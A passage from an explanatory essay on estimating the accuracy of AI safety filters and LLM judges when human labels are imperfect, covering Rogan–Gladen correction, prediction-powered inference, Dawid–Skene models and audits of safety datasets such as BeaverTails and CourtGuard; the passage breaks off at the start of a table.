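*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example where a new test detects 80 percent of cases, and the reference test detects only half of them but never gives a false positive. Measuring the new test against the reference gives the correct 80 percent if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96 percent if their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4.

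Raters and a filter can make the same mistakes if they read the same incomplete evidence, even if the filter never trained on the raters' labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, describes studies in which experts mark signs of disease on the same X-ray that the model reads. These studies can show whether the model finds what experts see on an X-ray, but not whether it detects the disease. In the diet example, the raters and Filter A both saw only the final reply, and they missed the same 20 harmful replies.

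Before correcting for label errors, a company should therefore ask how the raters' mistakes could be connected to the filter's. If the test labels come from the same team, screen and policy as the training labels, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Independence is more plausible if the raters see the whole conversation and the filter sees one message, although both could still misjudge an unusually subtle reply.

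### Recovering the true share of harmful replies

The labels in the example mark 13.5 percent of replies as harmful, but the true figure is 10 percent. A company that knows the labels' sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can work back to it. The share marked harmful, p, consists of the harmful replies that the raters catch and the harmless ones that they flag by mistake. If θ is the true share,

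p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the example's figures, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085/0.85 = 0.10. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, the company needs a calibration set of replies that have both an ordinary label and a verdict from someone it trusts more.

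The same error rates can be used to correct the filter's detection rate. Let a be the share of all replies that are harmful and flagged by the filter, and b the share that are harmless and flagged. The filter flags 14 percent of replies, so a + b = 0.14. The raters also flag some of these replies, which make up 8.775 percent of all replies, so 0.90a + 0.05b = 0.08775. Solving the equations gives a = 0.095, and dividing by the true share of harmful replies, 0.10, gives the correct detection rate of 95 percent. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives corrections of this type for medicine. They assume that the two tests err independently, which the paper describes as reasonable if, for example, the tests work by different mechanisms.

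When the filter and the raters tend to make the same errors, the corrected detection rate can be wrong without anything in the company's data revealing the mistake. Suppose the filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful replies. If its errors were independent of the raters' errors, 72 of those 80 would also carry a harmful label. If 77 carry one because the filter and the raters tend to notice the same cases, the correction gives a detection rate of 86 percent instead of 80. In simulations for *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were dependent.

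The Rogan–Gladen formula is also unstable when the labeller is weak. Its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J, and is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60 percent, J is 0.2, and any error in the measured share of flagged replies becomes five times larger in the estimate. This labeller would flag 42 percent of replies when 10 percent are harmful. If a sample happened to contain 44 percent flags, the formula would estimate that 20 percent of replies are harmful, and at 39 percent flags it would estimate −5 percent.

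For rare harms, the labels' specificity (the share of acceptable content they correctly leave unflagged) matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Suppose that share is 0.1 percent, and the model catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable posts. Then about half its flags are wrong, and the measured share is 90 percent too high. Missing 10 percent of violations matters less, because that alone would lower the measured share by only a tenth.

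Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. Estimating a tiny false-positive rate takes many human checks of acceptable posts, so always correcting could add more noise than it removes. Dobi and colleagues also draw the posts for human checking from the same weighted sample as the daily measurement, because the model may make more mistakes on widely viewed posts than on an ordinary test set.

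No correction helps if the labeller never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check meant to catch its failures. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. With p = 0, the numerator of the formula is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative, so the estimated defect rate is at most zero. The check missed the defects because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but none of these notes could trigger a failure.

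### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the estimate without using error rates. It uses a human-labeled sample to measure how far the automated labels are off on average, then subtracts the difference. Suppose an LLM judge flags 13.5 percent of a large set of replies. People label 200 of them, drawn at random, and mark 20 as harmful, while the judge flags 27 of the same 200. The judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the full set is 13.5 − 3.5 = 10 percent. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are, and the weight falls to zero if the judge is useless.

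In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods mathematically and in simulations, and proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table uses their formulas to give the standard error of the estimated share of harmful replies, in percentage points. The figures are for a true share of 10 percent, 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts.

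| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Judge with 60% sensitivity, 60% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| PPI | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Every method improves slightly on using the 200 human labels alone when the judge is good. But with a poor judge, Rogan–Gladen is useless and ordinary PPI is worse than using the human labels alone.

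Rogan–Gladen does have one real advantage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it stays unbiased when the mix of items differs between the calibration set and the test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Safety teams often build calibration sets with extra harmful examples, because a random sample contains so few. Suppose half the calibration replies are harmful. There the judge flags 47.5 percent, which is 2.5 points too few, so ordinary PPI would add 2.5 points to the test result and report 16 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still return 10 percent. (PPI can cope if the analyst knows how much more often each kind of reply entered the sample, and reweights accordingly.)

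Lee and colleagues also supply a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets. Without such an interval, a company can run a cheap LLM judge on a million replies and report a tiny margin of error, even though most of the real uncertainty comes from 200 human labels.

Reusing one calibration set for several models can make a more harmful model look safer. Suppose 10 percent of model A's replies and 12 percent of model B's are harmful. The judge catches 90 percent of A's harmful replies but only 70 percent of B's, which are subtler, and its specificity is 95 percent for both. It therefore flags 13.5 percent of A's replies and 12.8 percent of B's. If the company corrects both figures using the error rates it measured on A, it gets 10 percent for A and 9.2 percent for B, and wrongly concludes that B is safer.

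Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A correction that shared calibration between the models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before sharing calibration, but this requires much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save.

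Whether a judge saves human effort depends on how well it separates the classes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, giving 56 judge–model pairings. For the same precision, only 6 of the pairings would need fewer human labels with a Rogan–Gladen correction than with hand-checking a random sample of answers. On a second test, which included images, none would. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 gets about 81 percent of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right almost as often. PPI++ would have made better use of these judges.

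### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the calibration labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. Choi and colleagues work out the effect of errors in human labels in an appendix. If the labels contain errors, a judge's sensitivity measured against them shows how well it agrees with people, not how well it detects harm.

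In the running example, 10 percent of replies are harmful. If the people labeling them catch 90 percent of the harmful replies and correctly pass 95 percent of the harmless ones, they mark 13.5 percent of all replies as harmful. Both Rogan–Gladen and PPI will then move any judge's estimate toward 13.5 percent, even if the judge was perfect and had correctly reported 10 percent. Adding calibration labels narrows the confidence interval around 13.5 percent rather than the true 10 percent.

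Even careful annotators make labeling errors. For *Catching One in Five*, two annotators independently checked 80 conversations using the same written guide. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one annotator had found a real defect that the other had missed.

If the company knows the human error rates, it can apply the correction twice, once for the people and once for the judge. The people's errors must also be independent of the judge's, and the company needs a still more trustworthy set of labels to learn the human error rates. Choi and colleagues conclude that when human reliability is unknown, determining the true rate generally requires further assumptions or more than one human label per item.

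### Estimating error rates without the truth

Another approach, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, uses repeated labels to estimate every rater's error rates and every item's true class together, with no trusted labels. It is the best-known example of a latent-class model, in which each item belongs to a class that nobody observes directly.

The model has three parts. Each class has a prevalence. Each rater has a confusion matrix, which lists how often that rater gives each label to items of each class. With two classes, this comes down to a sensitivity and a specificity. Finally, once an item's true class is fixed, the raters' errors are independent. The computer looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable, usually as follows:

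1. Give each reply a starting probability of being harmful, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a reply, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with the overall prevalence.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each reply is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is where the method departs from a majority vote. Suppose 10 percent of replies are harmful. Ana has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, while Ben and Cleo each have 60 and 80 percent. If only Ana flags a reply, the odds that it is harmful are

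(0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.05) × (0.4/0.8) × (0.4/0.8) = 0.5

which is a probability of 33 percent. If Ben and Cleo flag it and Ana doesn't, the probability is just under 10 percent. A majority vote would call the reply harmless when only Ana flagged it, and harmful when Ben and Cleo did, although Ana's flag alone is the stronger evidence.

Majority voting also needs every rater to be right more than half the time on both classes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small language model that accepted 79 percent of wrong answers and 88 percent of right ones. Taking the majority of repeated votes from this model would still accept most wrong answers. A latent-class model can in principle use the language model's ratings, because it requires only that the rater accept right answers more often than wrong ones. That requirement also identifies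 which hidden class contains the right answers. In practice, a gap of only nine percentage points makes the classes hard to tell apart.

Two raters are not enough if all the items come from one population. Each reply has four possible outcomes: both raters flag it, only one of them does (two ways), or neither does. The shares add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. In the 1,000-reply example, with the labels and the filter as the two raters, these three explanations produce exactly the same four shares:

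| Explanation | Share harmful | Labels: sensitivity / specificity | Filter: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make errors | 10% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| The labels are perfect | 13.5% | 100% / 100% | 65% / 94% |
| The filter is perfect | 14% | 63% / 95% | 100% / 100% |

A company that assumes its labels are correct has picked the middle row without evidence, and collecting more replies would not help it tell which row is right.

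A third independent rater solves the problem. Three raters can label an item in eight possible ways, and the frequencies of these outcomes supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the raters make errors independently and each does better than chance, only one solution fits.

Another option is to add a second population. According to *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022), the statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that applying two imperfect tests to two populations is enough, under mild conditions, to estimate the tests' error rates and the prevalences. Each population supplies three numbers, which gives six numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, and each test must have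 the same error rates in both populations.

A company could try this with ordinary conversations and deliberate attacks on its chatbot. Harm is surely more common among the attacks, but the harmful replies there may also be better disguised, in which case the error rates would differ. When only one dataset is available, *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) suggests splitting it into two populations by statistical clustering. Equal error rates are even less safe to assume then, because the split may put the obvious cases in one population and the hard-to-label cases in the other.

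This method depends on the raters making errors independently. Allowing each pair of the three raters to share errors adds two unknowns per pair, one for harmful items and one for harmless items. The model then has 13 unknowns, but there are still only seven numbers to estimate them from. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* encounters this limit with cancer tests and makes the model solvable by assuming, among other things, that the reference test's errors are independent of the other test's.

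In the diet example, all three raters flagged the same 30 of 200 replies and passed the rest. Dawid–Skene would estimate that each rater is perfectly accurate and that 15 percent of the replies are harmful, when the true figure is 25 percent. The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it gives perfect scores to raters who all make the same mistakes.

LLM judges are especially likely to share blind spots. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that they learn from overlapping text, synthetic data and one another's outputs, so their errors can be related in any number of ways. Without assuming that errors are independent, the paper finds that the data allow only a range of answers. A range is less satisfying than the single estimate Dawid–Skene gives, but it better reflects the uncertainty when the judges are similar models.

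The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each item has one true class. According to *AGORA* (2026), if quality is a matter of degree, the estimate settles on the best-fitting model with distinct classes, which is still the wrong model however much data there is. The assumption also fails when raters hold different standards, as the mental-health experts did when they rated AI replies about suicide. Newer models such as NUTMEG are designed to separate these differences from error.

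### Reliable raters who measure something else

All the corrections for random error assume that raters are trying, imperfectly, to report the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines a case in which two groups of raters reliably reported different things. The case comes from SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, given the same instructions, rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

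Narayanan had an LLM judge rate the same summaries. Across the four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The judge would have seemed fairly good to a developer who had hired the experts and worthless to one who had hired the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, so carelessness does not easily explain the judge's low correlation with them. Each crowdworker's scores correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts. With reliability this high, Spearman's correction raises the judge's correlation only from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts, and from 0.030 to 0.033 with the crowdworkers. A developer with only the crowd ratings would see reliable labels and a correlation near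 zero, and would conclude that the judge was at fault.

A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Narayanan also tested versions of the judge from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

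The difference lies partly in what each group's ratings depended on. The system that wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended instead on which article the summary was about. A developer who wants to rank summarizing systems therefore has a strong reason to distrust the crowd labels. Checking what explains the variation in ratings can expose a problem that doesn't show up in reliability measures. It doesn't prove the experts right, and Narayanan doesn't claim that it does.

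The two groups also worked under different conditions. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second, which probably made them look more reliable than three independent experts would. Narayanan could not determine why the groups diverged, and the study covers only one family of judges and one dataset, which contains summaries instead of harmful replies. Few public datasets could be used to repeat the test, because it needs separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups. Most datasets have a single group or merge everyone's ratings into one label.

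## Crowd labels and the audits that rechecked them

Developers often buy safety labels from crowdworkers, people hired in large numbers for short rating tasks. BeaverTails is an early large example, and one of the first cost models for chatbots was trained on data labelled the same way. Other researchers have since rechecked samples of BeaverTails and several other datasets, changing between 0.5 and 27.5 percent of the safe/unsafe labels. Much of that variation probably comes from how each team chose its items and what its reviewers could see.

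### How crowdworkers labelled the data for an early cost model

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered each question several times, and more than 70 college-educated crowdworkers judged the answers. A quality control department rechecked their work and kept in regular contact with the researchers. In Coyne's terms, the workers served mainly to extend the designers' judgment.

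The workers rated in two stages. They first judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. A pair was safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so a pair with a dangerous question could still be safe if the answer removed the risk. Workers then saw several answers to the same question, along with their safety labels, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers had to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, but a worker who doubted a label could flag it for the researchers to re-evaluate.

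Ji and colleagues credit the two stages with bringing the workers' judgments closer to the research team's. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same method and explains why helpfulness and harmlessness were ranked separately. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives complete, well-organized advice. Workers asked to pick the "better" answer must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and careful people can do this differently. With separate questions, they can call the advice more helpful and the refusal less harmful.

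The workers still disagreed often. The larger version of BeaverTails has 99,734 distinct pairs with about 3.3 ratings each. Workers agreed 81.68 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, 62.39 percent on which answer was more helpful, and 60.91 percent on which was less harmful. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50 percent agreement.

About 55 percent of the safety labels are "unsafe", so chance agreement is about 51 percent and the 81.68 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. If every pair has a right answer and workers make independent errors equally often on both classes, each worker is right about 90 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Ji and colleagues ran their own experiments on the smaller version of the dataset, in which only one worker labelled each of the 30,207 pairs. By this estimate, about one in ten of those labels would be wrong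 unless quality control caught the error, and there was no second rating to show which ones.

Dai and colleagues used such ratings to train a cost model. It gives each answer a cost, C, which should be above zero if the answer is harmful and below zero if it is harmless. During training, each labelled answer adds a penalty of

−log σ(s × C)

where s is +1 if the workers called the answer harmful and −1 if they called it harmless, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer with a cost of 2 adds a penalty of 0.13 if its label is "harmful" and 2.13 if its label is "harmless". Training reduces the total penalty, so a wrong label pulls the cost toward the wrong side of zero. A similar penalty pushes the cost of the answer that workers ranked as more harmful above the cost of the other. Dai and colleagues then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while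 keeping its average cost under a limit, which means that any consistent mistake by the workers became part of the safety constraint.

On test data, the cost model's scores form two clusters that largely match the safe and unsafe labels. But those labels also came from crowdworkers, so this result mainly shows that the model learned to reproduce the workers' judgments, much as the filter learned its raters' mistakes.

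### Rechecking the hardest prompts

The highest published rate of changed labels is 27.5 percent, from *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026). To build a dataset called AIMS, they had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix. Reviewers changed 15.2 percent of the prompts from "safe" to "harmful" and 12.3 percent from "harmful" to "safe". Ferrao and colleagues attribute the original labels to automated labellers, so this was not a check on crowdworkers.

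They also chose prompts that classifiers found hard, rather than a random sample. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70 percent of these were adversarial, meaning their wording disguised the request. The error rate on these prompts does not apply to the whole dataset. If such prompts made up 5 percent of a dataset and 3 percent of the other labels were wrong, the overall error rate would be only 4.2 percent, even if all the label changes were correct.

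Reviewing only the cases that classifiers are uncertain about can also miss labelling errors. If the original labellers had marked every request for a starvation diet as acceptable, classifiers trained on their labels would probably have learned to accept such requests with confidence, so none would have reached the reviewers.

The reviewers were six university students who had taken courses in language processing. They saw only the prompt, so they could not defer to the original label or to each other. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which Ferrao and colleagues later reduced to safe or harmful. The median time per prompt was 57 seconds.

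More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts, and their kappa was 0.55. If about half of those prompts were harmful, two students disagreed on roughly 22 percent of them. The students would therefore have changed about 22 percent of the labels even if another student had written the originals, which is only a little less than the 27.5 percent they actually changed.

If each prompt has a right answer, and errors are independent and equally common in both classes, the two disagreement rates imply that about 13 percent of the students' labels were wrong, compared with about 20 percent of the originals. On this rough estimate, the students' labels would be more accurate, but many of their changes would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

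Ferrao and colleagues also trained the same model on each set of labels and tested it on other safety benchmarks. Training on the students' labels raised its average F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.800 to 0.811. This is modest support for the new labels.

### Rechecking everything with the labels in view

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem in *ATBench* by checking their whole dataset. It contains 1,000 records of AI agents working through multi-step tasks, including their use of software tools. A language model generated the records from plans that specified the risk and the intended outcome, and a language-model check removed implausible ones. Five of the researchers then reviewed all the remaining records and their labels. Two checked each record, and a third settled any disagreement.

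The reviewers changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe/unsafe verdicts. Unsafe records also had labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The reviewers changed 165 of these labels, across 129 records.

These reviewers could see the existing labels and had to decide whether the record adequately supported them. Approving a reasonable label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. There are 14 kinds of failure, and several may fit the same record, so a reviewer who would have picked "flawed planning" might still accept "acting without confirmation".

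In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the labels the audit had approved.

| | Labels changed in the audit | Students' labels that differed from the audited ones |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 64 of 497 (13%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |
| How the agent failed | 67 of 497 (13%) | 49 of 150 (33%) |
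| Resulting harm | 34 of 497 (7%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

The reviewers may have deferred to the existing labels and changed too few of them, which would fit the gap in the last two rows. Li and colleagues point to another cause for the middle row: some kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

The students' study covered only unsafe records and their detailed labels, so it cannot confirm the low number of changed verdicts. The verdicts may be accurate, since the generator produced safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario by design. But the answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model Li and colleagues tested, differed from 236 of the 1,000 verdicts. Most of those differences are probably the model's mistakes, but some may be errors in the verdicts.

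### Rechecking only the disagreements

An audit can save effort by reviewing only the items where a good model's output differs from the label. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) did this in *CourtGuard*, using their own filter of the same name. In the filter, one language-model agent argues that a reply breaks a written policy, another defends the reply, and a third gives the verdict. They tested it on samples from eight datasets and had three people review cases where its verdict differed from the existing label. The reviewers changed a label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 22 of the 150 labels in the BeaverTails sample (14.67 percent) and 39 of the 270 in a sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations (14.44 percent).

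Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. The "unsafe" answers in BeaverTails included statistics on who drives taxis and a description of foxglove that warned the plant could be toxic. In another dataset, a ready-to-send bomb threat was labeled "safe".

Other label changes are harder to accept. One user asked how to find Los Angeles "chop shops", garages that take apart stolen cars. The published excerpt of the reply suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and asking at junkyards. The reviewers agreed with CourtGuard that the reply was unsafe because it could enable car theft. People who read an argument for changing a label before they decide may defer to the argument, just as the ATBench reviewers may have deferred to existing labels.

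The reviewers never looked at replies on which CourtGuard and the label agreed, so any mistakes the two shared stayed in the data. This means 14.67 percent would not be the error rate of BeaverTails even if every change was right.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this procedure discrepant analysis, and it favours the test under evaluation. Reviewers recheck only the disagreements, all of which initially count as errors by the new test. Agreements count as correct and nobody rechecks them, so the review can raise the test's measured accuracy but cannot lower it.

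The size of the bias depends on whether the errors are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and it disagrees with the labels on about 100 replies. Suppose an infallible reviewer settles all of those. On average, 2.25 harmless replies that both the filter and the raters flagged keep the label "harmful", and 0.5 of a harmful reply that both missed keeps the label "harmless". The measured detection rate is then

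(95 + 2.25) / (100 − 0.5 + 2.25) = 95.6 percent

instead of 95. This is a tiny bias, and the result is far better than the 65 percent that the original labels gave. The review works because nearly all the wrong labels are among the disagreements. With the filter that learned the raters' mistakes, almost none of them are.

| | Filter with independent errors | Filter that learned the raters' mistakes |
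|---|---|---|
| True detection rate | 95% | 86% |
| Measured with the original labels | 65% | 95% |
| Measured after a perfect review of disagreements | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Wrong labels that the review corrects | 52 of 55 | 3 of 55 |

For this second filter, the review makes a misleading result slightly worse. The company would also trust the result more because it had paid for an expert audit.

Discrepant analysis can also change which system looks best. Before the review, a version of CourtGuard with one round of debate matched 1,523 of the 1,785 labels across the eight samples. A rival method, in which several copies of the model Llama-3-70B vote, matched 1,529. After the review, CourtGuard matched 1,619 and the rival 1,593. Some of CourtGuard's gain of 96 is surely deserved. But the review left wrong labels in place when CourtGuard had made the same mistake, and these still counted against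 the rival where it had answered correctly. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that removing label noise makes CourtGuard's lead over older filters more pronounced, but the way they chose which labels to review would tend to produce a larger lead anyway.

A company can reduce the bias by also reviewing a random sample of the replies on which the filter and the raters agree, without showing reviewers the label or the filter's output. In the example, the filter that learned the raters' mistakes flags 128 of the replies that the raters flagged, and 43 of those are harmless. Reviewing 30 of the 128 would turn up about ten wrong labels. Harmful replies that the filter and the raters both missed are harder to find, because they make up only about ten of the roughly 822 replies that both passed. A sample of 30 would probably contain none of them.

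### Labels for the wrong unit

Some label changes in the CourtGuard audit did not correct a mistake. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that datasets label different things. ToxicChat has one label for toxicity and another for attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful replies. In several sampled conversations, the chatbot's reply was missing or empty. An empty reply cannot help anyone cause harm, so it is safe by the audit's standard, although the original label may correctly describe the user's message.

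The same confusion can invalidate a test of a filter. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One chatbot refuses and offers help with the user's own network, while another lists the steps. A label on the prompt is the same for both exchanges, but only the second is harmful.

Mishra and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the 1,050 exchanges that two people had checked. The prompt labels from the original datasets matched one person's verdicts 61.05 percent of the time (kappa 0.24) and the other's 57.43 percent (kappa 0.17). The two people agreed with each other far more often. Most of the mismatches were prompts labeled "malicious" that had received a safe reply.

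The prompt labels matched the LLM judge's verdicts on only 50.46 percent of all exchanges (kappa 0.06). The published totals imply that only about 7 percent of the replies to prompts labeled malicious were harmful. If a company tested filters against the prompt labels, a filter that flagged exactly the replies the judge considered harmful would therefore appear to catch only about 7 percent of harm. A filter that blocked every prompt labeled malicious would get a perfect score, even though it would stop about 14 safe replies for each harmful one.

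These figures overstate the effect of choosing the wrong unit, because the definition of "malicious" differs too. In two of the four source datasets, "malicious" means prompt injection, which is text meant to override a chatbot's instructions. An injection can be an attack even if it requests something harmless. Those two datasets supplied about 84 percent of the malicious labels.

A comparison between chatbots avoids this problem. Mishra and colleagues gave seven models the same 6,000 prompts, and 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Of those, 159 drew a harmful reply from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. For the 491 prompts that drew harmful replies from some models but not all, no single label could be right for every model, whatever the labelers meant by "malicious".

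Prompt labels suit a filter that screens requests before the chatbot answers. The AIMS labels fit this use because the students judged what the user wanted from the prompt alone. To test a filter that screens replies, a company needs people to judge the question and answer together, as the BeaverTails workers did, and new labels whenever a different model writes the answers.

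## Expert panels and adjudication

A company that distrusts crowd labels can pay subject experts instead, such as psychiatrists for replies about suicide. Experts are expensive, so panels are usually small. Experts also disagree, so the company has to turn their ratings into one label for each reply.

Practice varies widely even in medicine, where researchers have long tested image-reading software against specialists. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing software that reads images of the eye. One person graded the images in 29 of the datasets, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. Researchers did not report the number for the other 54. When graders disagreed, some teams let them discuss the case, some took a vote, some had them regrade the image until everyone agreed, and some asked a senior clinician to decide.

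### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Most procedures start with independent double rating, in which two people label each item without seeing each other's answers. Items on which they agree usually go into the dataset without further review, so any mistake they both make stays in. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the items on which they disagree.

Some teams discard the hardest items. For *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes, and the researchers dropped any eye that got three different grades. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, went further. It used seven automated judges to label each chatbot reply and discarded any reply that one to four of them flagged. Discarding hard items gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier. Suppose raters disagree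 about a quarter of all replies, and a filter is right on 97 percent of the clear cases and 65 percent of the others. The filter is right 89 percent of the time overall, but it would score 97 percent on a test of clear cases alone.

In discussion to consensus, the raters compare their reasons and settle on one label. This works well when a rater has overlooked something. In the study of the food-ordering chatbot, nearly all the disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a real defect, and pointing it out would probably have resolved the disagreement. But a rater can also prevail through rank or persistence, and the final labels look unanimous either way. A team therefore needs to calculate agreement from the ratings given before the discussion.

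The information raters see during the discussion also matters. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the researchers rechecked labels for hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). They could see the original label and the answers of the two language models whose accuracy they were measuring. If they could not agree, they took a vote among five labels: the original, the two models' and their own two. With a yes/no label, the researchers' opposing votes cancel out, so whenever the two models gave the same answer, that answer became the label used to score them.

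A tie-breaking rater is usually more senior than the original raters. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease, and a retina specialist decided the cases on which they disagreed. This saves the specialist's time, because they review only a fraction of the images, but it means one person's standard decides every disputed case.

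The system under test can also act as a rater. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the researchers kept any grade that the algorithm and a regional grader agreed on if the image had not gone to adjudication. This has the same flaw as the CourtGuard audit. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against rechecking only the disagreements.

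Majority vote is quick and gives no one person the final say, but a 2–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous panel. It can also overrule the only rater able to recognize a harm. For example, if one of three raters has had an eating disorder and recognizes a piece of diet advice as dangerous, the other two can outvote her.

### How a tie-breaker changed a harm rate

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) examines how three language models treat disabled people. One harm it considers is a model telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four people with experience of disability labelled 525 pairs of prompts and replies, with two people on each pair. The two raters agreed on 382 pairs, and a fifth rater decided the other 143, labelling 57 harmful and 86 safe.

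The harm rate was 17.5 percent among the agreed pairs and 23.6 percent across all pairs once the fifth rater had settled the disputed ones. The rate rose because both the original four raters and the fifth labeled the disputed pairs harmful more often than the agreed pairs had been. The fifth rater was less strict than the original four, labeling 40 percent of the disputed pairs harmful, compared with 50 percent of the original labels, which were split one to one on every disputed pair.

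Other ways of handling the same 143 pairs give very different results:

| Treatment of the disputed pairs | Harm rate |
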